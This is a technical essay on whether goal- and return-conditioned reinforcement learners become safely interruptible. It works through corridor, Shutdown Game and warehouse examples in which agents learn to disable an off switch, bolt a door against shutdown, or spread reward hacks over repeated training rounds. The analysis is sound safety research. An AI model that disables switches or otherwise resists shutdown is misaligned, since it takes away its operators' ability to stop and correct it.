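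The corridor with a separate button step illustrates this. Let reaching the far end be worth 1, and let each further step of delay multiply the value by 0.9. "Forward" is then worth 1, "go" is worth 0.9, and pressing the button first is worth 0.81, for every θ below 1. The learner therefore does not disable the switch, while an imitator of the same relabeled episodes becomes more likely to disable it as θ rises. If pressing the button took no extra time, the two routes would have equal value, because goal rewards do not include the penalty for pressing the button, but θ would still not affect which route the learner chose.

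This result does not hold for updates that contain several recorded rewards, and the same is true in ordinary Q-learning. Yang and colleagues use such updates because rewards for a relabeled goal are rare. If only one state in an episode reaches the goal, an n-step method gets n useful examples instead of the single one a one-step method gets. In the corridor with θ = 0.5 and k = 4, a two-step update gives "go" a value of 0.675. Pressing the button first is still worth 0.81, so the learner disables the switch.

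### Relabeling when the outcome depends on chance

In a random environment, hindsight experience replay overestimates the value of risky actions, which Schramm and colleagues call a survivorship bias. In their example, a robot can reach its goal by a short path across a square that stops it 75% of the time, or by a longer path without risk. The robot takes the long path when trained with ordinary Q-learning, but with hindsight relabeling it takes the short one and succeeds less often.

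A simplified case shows the size of the error. Suppose the risky action leads straight to the goal 25% of the time and to a dead end otherwise, and k = 4. Every success counts as an example for the goal, even when relabeled, because the substituted later state is the goal itself. A failure counts only if the method keeps the original goal, which happens one time in five. Out of 100 attempts, the learner therefore sees 25 successes and 15 failures for this goal and estimates the chance of success at 62.5%. If the safe path is worth 0.5 after discounting, the learner chooses the risky action, although that action's true value is 0.25. With k = 8, the estimate rises to 75%.

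This calculation assumes a limited set of goals, so a substituted goal can match the original. In a continuous space the two almost never match exactly, and Schramm and colleagues prove that the target for the original goal is then correct. The learned value may still be wrong because a neural network also generalizes from nearby goals.

Blier and Ollivier construct a more extreme case by adding one action to an arbitrary task. The action sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there permanently. Relabeling then treats the action as a good way to reach wherever the agent ended up. In theory and in their experiments, the agent learns to always choose this action, whatever its goal. In effect, it has learned to seek a shutdown, even though no operator is involved.

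When the log records intended actions, the learner also treats an operator's interruptions as chance, and so underestimates them. In the corridor with k = 4, ordinary Q-learning on intended actions disables the switch once θ exceeds 0.1. With hindsight relabeling, the threshold rises to about 0.36, because most halted trips no longer count as failed attempts to reach the far end. At θ = 0.3, the learner with relabeling leaves the switch alone only because underestimating interruptions partly offsets the error of treating them as chance.

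Researchers have proposed several corrections for the bias:

- *ARCHER* (2018) points out that relabeling assumes the agent would have chosen the same action for the substituted goal. It compensates by giving relabeled steps more aggressive rewards than real ones.
- Blier and Ollivier avoid substituting goals in this way. Their method, δ-DQN, calculates the contribution of a rare goal reward exactly instead of waiting to observe it. It is unbiased in random environments, but its updates are noisier.
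- Schramm and colleagues keep relabeling and weight each step to cancel the bias. In the simplified case above, a weight of 0.4 on successes and 2 on failures turns the apparent 62.5% back into 25%. A second network output learns how likely the agent is to reach each goal, and the weights come from these estimates.

Schramm and colleagues reject another published correction because its proof assumes that the next state is independent of the substituted goal. This assumption cannot hold in a random environment, because relabeling takes the goal from what happened after the step. Their own weights are exact only in the limit, and in practice they restrict the weights to a narrow range, which reduces noise but adds some bias. In their tests, which include a simulated car at a traffic light, their method counteracted the bias and learned about as quickly as the original.

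None of these corrections can replace a log of executed actions. A learner with perfect weights but a log of intended actions would estimate the frequency of interruptions correctly and still disable the switch above θ = 0.1, as ordinary Q-learning does.

### Training on records from many goals

In goal-conditioned imitation, the agent usually learns in rounds. It pursues various goals, relabels what happened, trains on it and starts again. Štrupl and colleagues, who treat goal-conditioned supervised learning as a special case of upside-down learning, say that this converges in a deterministic environment. They show that it can fail in a random environment, using an example with one decision and two goals. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability α and otherwise to state 1, and action 1 does the reverse. The agent receives each state as its goal half of the time.

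Suppose α = 0.6 and the agent starts with the optimal policy, which always picks the action that matches the goal and succeeds 60% of the time. The agent's record contains both actions equally often, so 60% of the episodes that ended in state 1 contain action 1 and 40% contain action 0. After relabeling, the model picks the matching action only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Each later round gives the same result, however much data the agent collects. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the policies cannot approach the optimum whenever two goals require different actions in the same state, one step from the end, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

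An operator can turn a deterministic task into this example. If each action always leads to its own state and the operator swaps the agent's action 40% of the time, a log of intended actions looks exactly like the case of α = 0.6. A perfect agent that retrains on this log will follow its command only 60% of the time, even after the operator has left. If the log records executed actions instead, each recorded action matches the state that the agent reached, and the agent stays perfect. Q-learning would choose correctly with either log, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Rare swaps do little damage. If the operator swaps 1% of the actions, the retrained agent follows its command 99% of the time, which agrees with the stability result in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*.

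Eysenbach and colleagues explain such failures by splitting each round of training on relabeled data into two steps. The first step averages the actions that the agent took in a state, whatever goal it was pursuing, and the second gives more weight to the actions that tend to reach the desired goal. The weighting improves the policy, but the averaging can make it worse. In one of their examples, a single round lowers the reward by 13%, and they prove that in some environments performance falls with every round. Better networks or more data would not help, because the problem is in the distribution that the model learns.

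The same problem appeared in a simple navigation task with two goals, where the agent received one goal nine times as often as the other. It learned to reach the frequent goal well but did not find the best route to the rare one, because actions meant for the frequent goal dominated the average.

An operator's actions enter the average in the same way, and in a random environment, logging the executed actions does not prevent this. Suppose an agent has one goal, which action A reaches 40% of the time and action B 30%. The agent always chooses A, but the operator replaces half of its choices with B. Among the successes, A then has weight 0.5 × 0.4 and B has weight 0.5 × 0.3, so a model trained on them chooses A only 57% of the time. If the operator keeps doing this, the figure falls to 35% after the second round and 22% after the third. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent which always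 pursues a single goal will converge to the best policy for it, because there is nothing to average, but their proof assumes that the data come from the agent's own policy.

For agents with several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose to undo the averaging by training a second model to predict the recorded actions without being told the goal. They divide the first model's probabilities by the second's to measure how much an action helps to reach the goal, then multiply this ratio by the agent's previous policy for that goal to get the new policy. The median improvement was only 3% on an existing set of goal-reaching benchmarks, but 149% when they skewed the distribution of actions and 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. This suggests that the original benchmarks were too evenly balanced to reveal the problem.

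With an operator present, the division removes the operator's share of the actions in the current state, as long as the formula uses the agent's own previous policy rather than the interrupted one. It does not remove the effect of later interruptions. From the start of the corridor, the agent reaches the far end with probability 1 − θ after "go" and with probability 1 after disabling the switch, so a single update still favours disabling by a factor of 1/(1 − θ).

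## Whether asking for a high return makes the model disable its off switch

High returns come mostly from episodes that the operator did not interrupt. Asking a return-conditioned model for a high return therefore means asking it to act like the agents in those episodes, some of which avoided interruption by disabling the off switch. How much this matters depends mainly on how often the recorded agents disabled the switch and how hard it was to succeed without doing so. The figures for the small examples below are derived from Bayes' rule or a cited theorem, not from experiments.

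### Ignoring interruptions and preventing them

Asking for a high return can make a model act as if no interruption will come, which is close to what safe interruptibility requires. But it can also make the model favour actions that prevent interruptions, which violates safe interruptibility.

The warehouse robot from the beginning shows both effects. Its trips outside earn 1 unless a person has to shut it down in the rain. Only trips outside earned 1, so Q-learning always chooses to go outside, and so does a model with a target return of 1. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* points out that such a model imitates the actions in successful episodes but cannot reproduce the luck that helped them succeed. While the rain continues, the robot keeps going outside even though a person still shuts it down on half of its trips.

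Now suppose the robot can bolt the door behind it so that nobody can come out to stop it. Bolting the door takes nothing off its reward, and if the robot does it, it earns 1 in any weather. The recorded robot bolted the door on 10% of its trips. All of those trips earned 1, but only half of the others did, so it had bolted the door on 18% of the trips that earned 1. By the same calculation that sends it outside, a model with a target of 1 will bolt the door 18% of the time, up from 10% in the recorded trips.

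In the corridor example, a target of 10 avoids this because disabling the switch reduces the return by 1 and so never led to a return of 10. Bolting the door, however, does not reduce the return, so no target return can separate the robots that bolted it from those that were lucky with the weather.

### The Shutdown Game

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (Raymond D, 2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a return-conditioned model can perform well without learning to resist shutdown. It describes a "Shutdown Game" with two players. Player 1 plays an Atari game for a high score. Player 2 is a supervisor who, in 1% of games, presses a button that sets Player 1's reward to 0 and stops it from playing. Player 1 can disconnect the button at any time, without penalty and without giving up its normal move.

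The best policy is to disconnect the button immediately. But if the players in the training data rarely did this, then even the successful ones rarely did, so a model that predicts what a successful player would do will rarely do it either.

To see how rarely, suppose that disconnecting the button affects the score only by preventing a shutdown. A player who disconnects it reaches the target score with some probability q. A player who leaves it connected reaches the target with probability q times the chance of escaping interruption. The q cancels in Bayes' rule, which leaves

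odds of disabling among successful players = odds of disabling among all players / chance of escaping interruption

The odds of disabling the off switch are the probability of disabling it divided by the probability of not disabling it. In the Shutdown Game, the chance of escaping is 0.99, so conditioning on success multiplies these odds by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If 1% of the recorded players disconnected the button, the model disconnects it in 1.01% of games.

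The result depends on the supervisor acting in 1% of games rather than at 1% of steps. A commenter on *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* suggested a version in which the supervisor may press the button at every step. With a 1% chance per step, the odds that the model disables the button rise by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps and about 150 over 500. The table gives the model's chance of disabling the button for three rates of disabling in the data, assuming players decide at the start of the game whether to disable it.

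| Interruptions | Factor on the odds | 10% disabled it in the data | 1% disabled it | 0.1% disabled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance per game | 1.01 | 10.1% | 1.01% | 0.1% |
| 1% chance per step, 100 steps | 2.7 | 23% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 1% chance per step, 500 steps | 152 | 94% | 61% | 13% |

Raymond D's conclusion therefore holds for short games and rare interruptions. In long games with a constant risk of interruption, a habit can become common in the model even if only one in a thousand recorded players had it.

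Raymond D also expects the argument to break if the supervisor needs two successive actions to shut the player down. The post does not give a reason, but the odds formula suggests one. After the first action, a player who does nothing has little chance of escaping. If the supervisor completes 99% of the shutdowns, the factor at that moment is 100. A model trained on players who disconnected the button 1% of the time at that point would disconnect it about half the time.

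According to the post, ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike the model, would learn to disconnect the button. This is true of the game as described, even for Q-learning, because the supervisor changes the reward. If a shutdown instead made the player execute "do nothing" for the rest of the game, and the log contained those executed actions, Q-learning would learn the same value for disconnecting the button as for leaving it connected.

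Raymond D compares the model's behaviour to quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from the best few percent of actions in a trusted distribution instead of always taking the best one. Bayes' rule makes the comparison precise. Conditioning on success can multiply an action's probability by at most 1 divided by the overall success rate. If a tenth of the recorded games reached the target, the model disables the button at most ten times as often as the recorded players did. If one game in 10,000 reached it, the limit is a factor of 10,000, which offers almost no protection.

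### Success conditioning as a cautious update

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, by Daniel Russo, contains theorems that make this argument more exact, though it does not discuss off switches. Every episode in Russo's setting either succeeds or fails. The success-conditioned policy, π₊, follows the formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave for return-conditioned models, with success in place of the target return. It raises the probability of actions that succeeded more often than average under the behaviour policy, π₀.

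Russo proves that π₊ is the exact solution of a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods look for the policy that promises the largest improvement without moving too far from the present policy, because estimates of improvement become unreliable farther away. The improvement here is a first-order estimate, which measures the gain from changing the action at one step while the old policy makes all the later choices. The distance between the policies in a state is the χ² divergence,

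sum over all actions of (π₊(a | s) − π₀(a | s))² / π₀(a | s)

In success conditioning, the data determine how far the policy may move, whereas in other trust-region methods the designer chooses this limit. Russo calls the quantity that sets the limit action-influence. In a given state, it is the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean, with each action weighted by how often the behaviour policy chooses it. It is small when every action succeeds about equally often.

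The action-influence identity equates, in every state, the relative gain in the chance of success, the χ² divergence between the two policies, and the action-influence. We can check this at the start of the corridor example, with θ = 0.5 and success defined as a return of at least 9. "Go" makes up 90% of the recorded choices and succeeds half the time, while "disable, then go" makes up 10% and always succeeds.

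- The average success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The variance of the two rates is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225, so the action-influence is 0.0225 / 0.55² = 0.074.
- Conditioning raises the probability of disabling the switch from 0.1 to 0.182. The χ² divergence is 0.082² / 0.1 + 0.082² / 0.9 = 0.074.
- If the recorded behaviour continues in the corridor, the chance of success rises from 0.55 to 0.591, a relative gain of 0.074.

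The entire 7.4% gain at the start comes from disabling the switch more often. Inside the corridor with a working switch, "forward" always succeeds and "halt" always fails, and the recorded agent took each action half the time. The action-influence there is 1, and the model goes from halting on half its visits to never halting. Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from ignoring interruptions, and a smaller part from preventing them.

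When interruptions are more frequent, at θ = 0.99, the action-influence at the start rises a hundredfold, to about 7.4, and the model disables the switch 92% of the time. In Raymond D's original game, where 1% of players disconnect the button, the action-influence of disconnecting it is about one in a million.

Russo illustrates the small-influence case with two slot-machine arms that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the policy starts by choosing each arm equally often, one round of conditioning on success raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to always choosing the better arm. Russo treats this as the characteristic failure of success conditioning, which hardly changes a policy when the actions succeed about equally often. This failure is useful to an operator who wants the model to leave the switch alone.

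The χ² divergence also limits how much the probability of a rare action can rise. If an action has probability δ in the data and the divergence is at most ε, Russo's proof shows that the action's new probability is at most δ + √(εδ). With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, this is about 1%. With the same limit of 1 on the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of the difference between two distributions, the probability could reach about 16%.

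This bound gives less assurance when success without the rare action is unlikely, because ε equals the action-influence, which grows in that case. A rare disabling action stays rare only if successful agents usually don't need it. If one agent in 10,000 disables the switch and always succeeds, and the others succeed once in 10,000 attempts, the action-influence is about 2,500. The bound then exceeds 50%, and the model disables the switch about half of the time.

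Russo's guarantee that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate doesn't protect the off switch either, because disabling the switch counts as an improvement whenever interruptions cause failures. Another objection in the comments on *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* concerns repeated rounds of conditioning. The guarantee also holds for each later round, but Russo leaves the convergence of repeated rounds to future work. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies that question.

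### How the success threshold affects the switch

People often define success as a return above some threshold. Russo studied the effect of raising that threshold in a simulated choice among 100 arms. Ninety-nine arms had an average return of 0.5, but most of their returns were close to 0 or 1. The remaining arm had an average return of 0.9, and its returns were rarely far from that. The behaviour policy chose all arms equally often.

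Moderately high thresholds worked well because the reliable arm nearly always passed them, while the others often did not. These thresholds improved the average reward much more than an unbiased success criterion, which labels each episode a success with probability equal to its return. At still higher thresholds, the benefit disappeared and was then replaced by a loss, because the volatile arms were more likely to pass than the reliable one.

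The corridor example has nearly the same structure if we divide its returns by 10. Disabling the switch reliably earns 0.9, and leaving it alone earns 0 or 1, averaging 0.5 when θ = 0.5. The following table shows the effect of success conditioning on the choice at the start. Its last column assumes that the operator keeps halting half of the trips.

| Success criterion | Chance of disabling the switch | Average return with the operator present |
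|---|---|---|
| none (imitation) | 10% | 5.4 |
| success with probability return/10 | 17% | 5.67 |
| return of at least 9 | 18% | 5.73 |
| return of 10 | 0% | 5.0 |

A return of 10 scores worst in the last column and is the only criterion under which the model leaves the switch alone. Russo would call it misaligned with the true objective, because it favours the action with the lower average return. Paster and colleagues would say that it relies on luck. When the interruptions come from an operator, this is the result we want, because "go" is worth 10 in the uninterrupted task.

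So a very high threshold leads to the right choice here for the same reason it leads to bad gambles elsewhere. As with the bolted door, this protection would disappear if disabling the switch carried no penalty.

### Targets above every return in the data

The calculations so far assume that some recorded episodes reached the target. The commenter who proposed interruptions at every step was more concerned about users who ask for a score higher than any in the data. If the data reveal how shutdown works and the model generalizes well, it could infer that such a score requires disconnecting the button.

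Raymond D replied that the model predicts the action that winning agents would take, rather than choosing the action that leads to winning. Suppose that on the first turn, 99% of the recorded agents press a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them, and half of the agents win whether or not they pressed it. The model correctly learns that nearly all winners press the button, so it presses the button too, even if it has also learned that pressing is dangerous.

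The commenter answered that if the target is high enough, the model is extremely unlikely to reach it without disabling the switch, so disabling can become the expected action even if it was rare or absent in the data. On this view, the model would seldom respond to rare threats, but it could learn to get past a bottleneck that stops almost everyone. Raymond D was unsure how models generalize to unseen targets and thought the question was at least partly empirical.

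The odds formula gives very different results depending on how the model generalizes. Suppose players earn 1 point per step, face a 1% risk of interruption at each step, and never played for more than 100 steps in the data. They disconnected the button in 1% of games. A user now asks for 500 points in a longer game. A model that has learned the risk per step and extrapolates it correctly will disconnect the button 61% of the time. A model that treats 500 as if it were 100 will do so 2.7% of the time. Both models fit the training data equally well. Rawat points out more generally that the training objective does not constrain what a model does when its target is far above the returns in the data.

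Experiments suggest that the standard Decision Transformer often comes close to ignoring the target return. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) trained it on three datasets from a simulated two-legged walker. Its performance stayed steady when they asked for more than the best recorded return. RvS, the simpler network that takes the state and target as one input, became much worse on the dataset with mostly low returns. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer could disregard the return because it was a separate input. When they joined the return to the state to prevent this, the transformer's performance also fell quickly on unseen targets.

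Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found the same weakness with targets inside the range of the data. Attention scores determine how much each input contributes to a transformer's prediction, and they found that the scores for the returns were very low. On data from a simulated four-legged robot, with targets scaled from 0 to 100, the Decision Transformer missed its target by 23.2 points on average, compared with 3.5 for a version that processes the returns separately.

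These findings appear to conflict with the original experiments of Chen and colleagues, who reported a strong correlation between target and achieved returns on every task. In the Atari game Seaquest, their model exceeded the best return in its data when they set a target above it. How closely a model follows its target seems to vary with the task, the data and the architecture.

A model that ignores its target is unlikely to learn that a very high score requires disabling the switch, but it also can't benefit from a well-chosen target. In the corridor, a model that ignored its target completely would imitate the recorded actions, sometimes disabling the switch and sometimes halting.

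When a model does respond to an unattainable target, it may simply perform badly. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) argues from the bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues that, if the data contain mostly low returns, the achieved return must fall as the target rises above them. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) reports that a Decision Transformer that kept learning from its own episodes could perform poorly, and sometimes catastrophically, when asked for twice the optimal return. These findings don't indicate that the models would seek out an off switch, but they also don't rule out the models pressing one by accident.

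If a disabling action never occurs in the data, the success-conditioned policy gives it zero probability, however high the target. A trained network only approximates that policy, so it might still choose the action, but *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) found that the Decision Transformer had a limited ability to choose actions missing from its training data. The experiment removed the best actions in one state from the training data. Variants that adjusted their actions to increase a learned value could still select the removed actions.

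Newer models combine return conditioning with learned values to follow the target more closely, which changes how they respond to an impossible target. *Double Check My Desired Return* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates candidate actions for several returns near the target and executes the one whose estimated value is closest to the target. If the target exceeds every estimate, the model executes the action with the highest estimated value, so it disables its off switch only if that action has the highest estimate.

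Like the cautious learners discussed earlier, Pei and colleagues fit an expectile, with a weight ν on higher values that is set for training. In the corridor at θ = 0.5, the estimated return would be 10ν for "go" and 9 for disabling the switch. If a user asks for 20, the model would disable the switch when ν is below 0.9 and leave it alone when ν is above 0.9, as long as both actions are among the candidates.

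Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, also train a value estimate alongside the model, and they penalize the model when a higher target leads to an action with a lower value. They prove that as the target grows without limit, the model's action approaches the one with the highest value, provided the data cover all actions. Their value estimate adds one recorded reward to the value of the next action the model would take, rather than the next action in the data. Once training has made the model go forward in the corridor, "go" is worth 10 whatever θ was, and an impossible target leads the model to leave the switch alone.

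The commenter's prediction about good generalization therefore needs a qualification. A model that uses learned values to aim for an impossible return will disable the switch if and only if those values include the effects of interruptions.

### Strategies that provoke a shutdown

Shutdowns may also be more common under some strategies than others. A model that expects to use a strategy the supervisor usually stops would then have more reason to disconnect the button first. Raymond D accepted this objection and said that the argument assumes shutdowns aren't correlated with strategy and depends on the training data having a convenient structure.

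This is a strong assumption because operators rarely interrupt at random. Suppose a careful strategy scores 50 and never provokes a shutdown, while a reckless one scores 100 but leads the supervisor to press the button in 99% of games. The recorded players were reckless in 10% of games and disconnected the button in 1%, regardless of strategy. The supervisor shut down about 10% of all games. From that rate alone, we would expect asking for a high return to multiply the odds of disconnecting the button by about 1.1.

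With a target of 50, the model still disconnects the button 1% of the time. With a target of 100, only reckless players were successful. About half of them had disconnected the button and the other half escaped interruption by luck, so the model disconnects it about half of the time. The odds formula has to use the chance of escaping interruption among players who could reach the target, which may be much lower than the average across all players.

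### Lowering the sampling temperature

Even a small chance of disconnecting the button at each step adds up over a long game. If a model disconnects it with probability 0.1% per step, it will do so in about 9.5% of 100-step games. Raymond D suggested lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely actions more likely and unlikely ones less likely. This should greatly reduce the chance of disconnecting the button, with little effect on the rest of the game.

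At temperature T, the program raises each action's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, this means squaring each probability before rescaling. If the probability of disconnecting the button is 0.1% and the probability of leaving it alone is 99.9%, the chance of disconnecting it falls to about one in a million per step, or about 0.01% over 100 steps.

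Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to disable the switch if conditioning has already made disabling the more likely choice, and less likely otherwise. In the corridor with a target of "at least 9", a temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance of disabling the switch from 18% to 5% when θ = 0.5, but raises it from 92% to 99% when θ = 0.99.

Lowering the temperature can also make disabling more likely when it is fairly unlikely overall. Suppose a model gives a probability of 10% to disabling and 4.5% to each of 20 ordinary moves. Disabling is then the most likely action. Its probability rises to about 20% at T = 0.5 and approaches 100% as T approaches 0. A program can avoid this by sampling the ordinary move and the decision about the switch separately, which is possible in the Shutdown Game because a player can disconnect the button in addition to making any other move.

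### The missing direct test

The off-switch gridworld of Leike and colleagues tests interruptibility, but no published experiment appears to have used it, or a similar environment, to test a return-conditioned model. The studies of unseen target returns measure scores in games, robot simulations and similar tasks, where nobody interrupts the agent.

Recent shutdown evaluations mostly concern language models. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, and cites work by Schlatter and colleagues on shutdown resistance in some frontier language models. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small language model must choose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper cautions that a preference for "KEEP" does not show that the model is motivated by self-preservation.

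Raymond D thinks base language models, which have only learned to predict text, can simulate agents but are not agents themselves, and the post's argument is meant to cover agents built from such models. But these evaluations cannot test the odds formula, because they give the model no numerical target return and the rate of interruption in its training data is unknown.

A test in the gridworld could vary both the target return and the interruption rate. Pressing the button lengthens the route and lowers the return by a few points. If the data include an uninterrupted trip by the shortest route, a model that aims for exactly that trip's return should never press the button. If the model instead aims for any return that both routes can reach, its odds of pressing the button should be twice those in the data at the usual interruption rate of 50%, and ten times those in the data at 90%. A model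 that ignores its target should press the button equally often in all of these conditions, provided the recorded agents did.

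## Repeated rounds of training on successful episodes

One round of training on successful episodes may hardly change how often a model disables its off switch. In the Shutdown Game, it raises the rate from 1% to only 1.01%. But developers often repeat the procedure, using the trained model to gather new episodes and training it again on the successful ones. If the operator keeps interrupting, the increases compound. The figures below for the corridor and other small examples are derived from published formulas, not from experiments.

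### How a rare habit spreads

If success means reaching the end of the corridor, regardless of the return, then by the formula in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, one round of training multiplies the odds of disabling the switch by 1/(1 − θ). This is the same factor as with relabeled goals.

The model begins the next round with these higher odds. The operator still halts a share θ of the trips with a working switch, so the factor stays the same. After n rounds,

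odds of disabling = starting odds × (1/(1 − θ))ⁿ

If the agent disables the switch in 1% of the first episodes, the odds of disabling start at 1 to 99, and disabling becomes the majority choice once the odds have grown more than 99-fold. At θ = 0.5 the odds double each round, so this takes 7 rounds (2⁷ = 128). At θ = 0.01 the odds grow by about 1% each round, so it takes 458. The table gives the number of rounds for other starting points.

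| Disabling in the first episodes | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 21 | 219 |
| 1% | 7 | 44 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 66 | 688 |

A low initial rate of disabling the switch gives little protection when interruptions are frequent. At θ = 0.5, a model that starts at a tenth of the rate needs only about three more rounds to reach the same level. A developer who tracks only the success rate would also see nothing wrong. If the model starts by disabling the switch in 1% of episodes, ten rounds at θ = 0.5 increase that to 91%, which raises the success rate from about 50% to 96%.

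With limited data, chance can outweigh this trend. Suppose each round uses 1,000 episodes and 1% of them contain disabling. At θ = 0.01, selection raises that rate by about 0.01 percentage points, but random variation between batches is about 0.3 points, so disabling may well disappear before it becomes common. With only 100 episodes, there is a 37% chance that the first batch contains no disabling at all. In that case, a model that imitates the batch exactly will never disable the switch again. Russo lists the lack of forced exploration as a weakness of repeated success conditioning, since the model can get stuck with a poor policy, but here that lack would help the operator.

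### What stops the increase

Disabling interruption cannot spread through training if no episode in the data contains it. But a trained network may still do it by accident, and if even one such episode succeeds, the action enters the next round's data.

A penalty also stops the increase if it makes episodes with disabling count as failures, which happens when success requires a return of 10. One round of training then removes the behavior.

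Some methods avoid a threshold by keeping every episode and giving it a weight equal to its return. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, show that each round then multiplies an action's probability by its expected return, divided by the average expected return in that state. In the corridor, the odds of disabling change by a factor of

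9 / [10 × (1 − θ)]

At θ = 0.5 this value is 1.8, and disabling passes 50% after 8 rounds instead of 7. At θ = 0.01 it is 0.91, and disabling gradually disappears. The threshold between growth and decline is θ = 0.1, the same as for Sarsa, because both methods depend on how the penalty compares with the reward lost to interruptions.

Štrupl and colleagues prove that if all rewards are positive, no round lowers the expected return, and repeated rounds converge to the optimal policy. The corridor has rewards of 0 and −1, so their theorem doesn't cover it, but its returns are never negative and the formula still applies. The rounds approach a policy that is optimal for the process that produced the episodes, and this process includes the operator.

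Operators can also stop interrupting while the model collects its training episodes. The factor is then 1, so the odds that the model disables the switch stop growing but do not fall. A model that disables the switch 56% of the time after seven rounds will keep doing so if success still means reaching the end. Weighting episodes by return would lower the odds by a tenth per round, so returning to 1% would take 47 rounds. Collecting without interruptions is also feasible only where mistakes do little harm, such as in simulation, because operators usually interrupt for a reason.

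### REINFORCE and the question about policy search

The same analysis covers the basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE. In success conditioning, a developer collects episodes once and then takes many small training steps towards imitating the successful ones. Russo proves that if the developer takes only one step before collecting fresh episodes, the procedure is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the policy that has just gathered the data,

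direction that best improves imitation of successes = direction that best raises the success rate / success rate

Training on successful episodes and REINFORCE initially update the model in the same direction because both adjust the same action probabilities. REINFORCE gives failed episodes a weight of 0, which has the same effect as discarding them. Training only on successes also divides the gradient by the success rate, which changes only the size of the step. The directions stop agreeing after the first step because the model no longer matches the policy that produced its data.

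REINFORCE therefore moves in the same direction as repeated filtering, but more slowly while disabling is rare. Suppose REINFORCE directly adjusts the log-odds of disabling the switch, which has probability p. With a step size of 1, each update adds θ × p × (1 − p) to the log-odds on average. At p = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, an update raises the odds by only 0.5%, whereas a round of success conditioning doubles them. From that starting point, disabling becomes more likely than not after a little over 200 updates, compared with 7 rounds of success conditioning. If REINFORCE uses the actual returns instead of success and failure, it makes disabling more likely only when θ exceeds 0.1.

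This bears on whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible, a question Orseau and Armstrong left open. They cited two papers on such methods, one of which introduced REINFORCE. In the corridor, unmodified REINFORCE is not safely interruptible. This agrees with their Theorem 8, by which the policy that earns the most under interruption is not safely interruptible in general. Whether a small change could repair REINFORCE, as a one-line change repairs Sarsa, is a separate question.

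The published experiments leave a gap here. Langlois and Everitt tested an evolution strategy with the off switch, but they tried REINFORCE only in their one-state task, where its behaviour matched none of their four objectives. In that task, the override replaced the action that REINFORCE was learning about. Russo's result assumes that the policy being updated chose the actions, so it does not explain REINFORCE's behaviour there. It does apply at the start of the corridor, where the operator never intervenes.

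### Marks's case for models trained online

In the post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks takes a more hopeful view of repeated training. The main example is the online decision transformer, which learns from recordings, then acts in its environment and adds its own episodes to its training data. If the recordings are of human behaviour, the model gradually comes to imitate a mixture of that behaviour and its own.

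Marks sees several safety advantages in the first phase. The model does no damage by experimenting, because it does not act while it learns. Recordings of people also reflect values that the reward function may omit. If nobody in them knocks over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if the reward ignores vases. For the same reason, Marks expects little reward hacking, deception or resistance to being turned off. However, the model cannot do much better than the best people it imitates.

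The second phase removes that limit and may also remove the protection. Marks warns that after enough online training, bad behaviour could become normal and highly rewarded in the data. The online decision transformer also has to keep some randomness in its choices, so it can by chance take a disabling action that no recording contains. Still, Marks expects new behaviour to spread slowly, which would give people time to notice it and respond. Marks presents these arguments as suggestive sketches worth testing experimentally.

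A commenter disputed that a reward hack would spread slowly. In Marks's example, a model trains on its last 10,000 episodes, one of which contains a newly discovered reward hack, and aims for returns in the top 5%. The commenter argued that a capable model could learn from this single episode that much higher returns exist, and change its behaviour at once. Marks replied that the model learns to imitate past episodes with the requested return. Only one of the 500 best episodes contains the hack, so a model that always hacked would predict the other 499 badly.

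Marks is right about a single round if the model reproduces the frequencies in its data, but hacking can still spread quickly over repeated rounds. Suppose each round replaces all 10,000 episodes, and every hack lands in the top 5%. The model hacks in 0.2% of the next batch, or 20 episodes. These are 4% of the new top 500, so the following batch contains 400 hacks. Those are 80% of the top 500, so the batch after that contains 8,000. An overseer who misses the first 20 has one more batch in which hacking is still uncommon. Disabling an off switch would spread just as fast if it reliably put an episode in the top 5%.

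Marks suggests two ways to slow this down. People could give negative feedback on the first instances, before they become common. Developers could also draw a fixed share of the training episodes, such as half, from the original human recordings. To work out the effect of the second proposal in the corridor, suppose that disabling occurs in 1% of the human recordings and that the other half of the training episodes are the model's own successful trips, where success again means reaching the end.

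| Interruption rate θ | Rate at which disabling settles |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 45% |

Human recordings keep the rate of disabling low as long as one round of training less than doubles the odds of disabling, which means θ is below 0.5. Above that, the new half of the data adds disabling faster than the human recordings dilute it.

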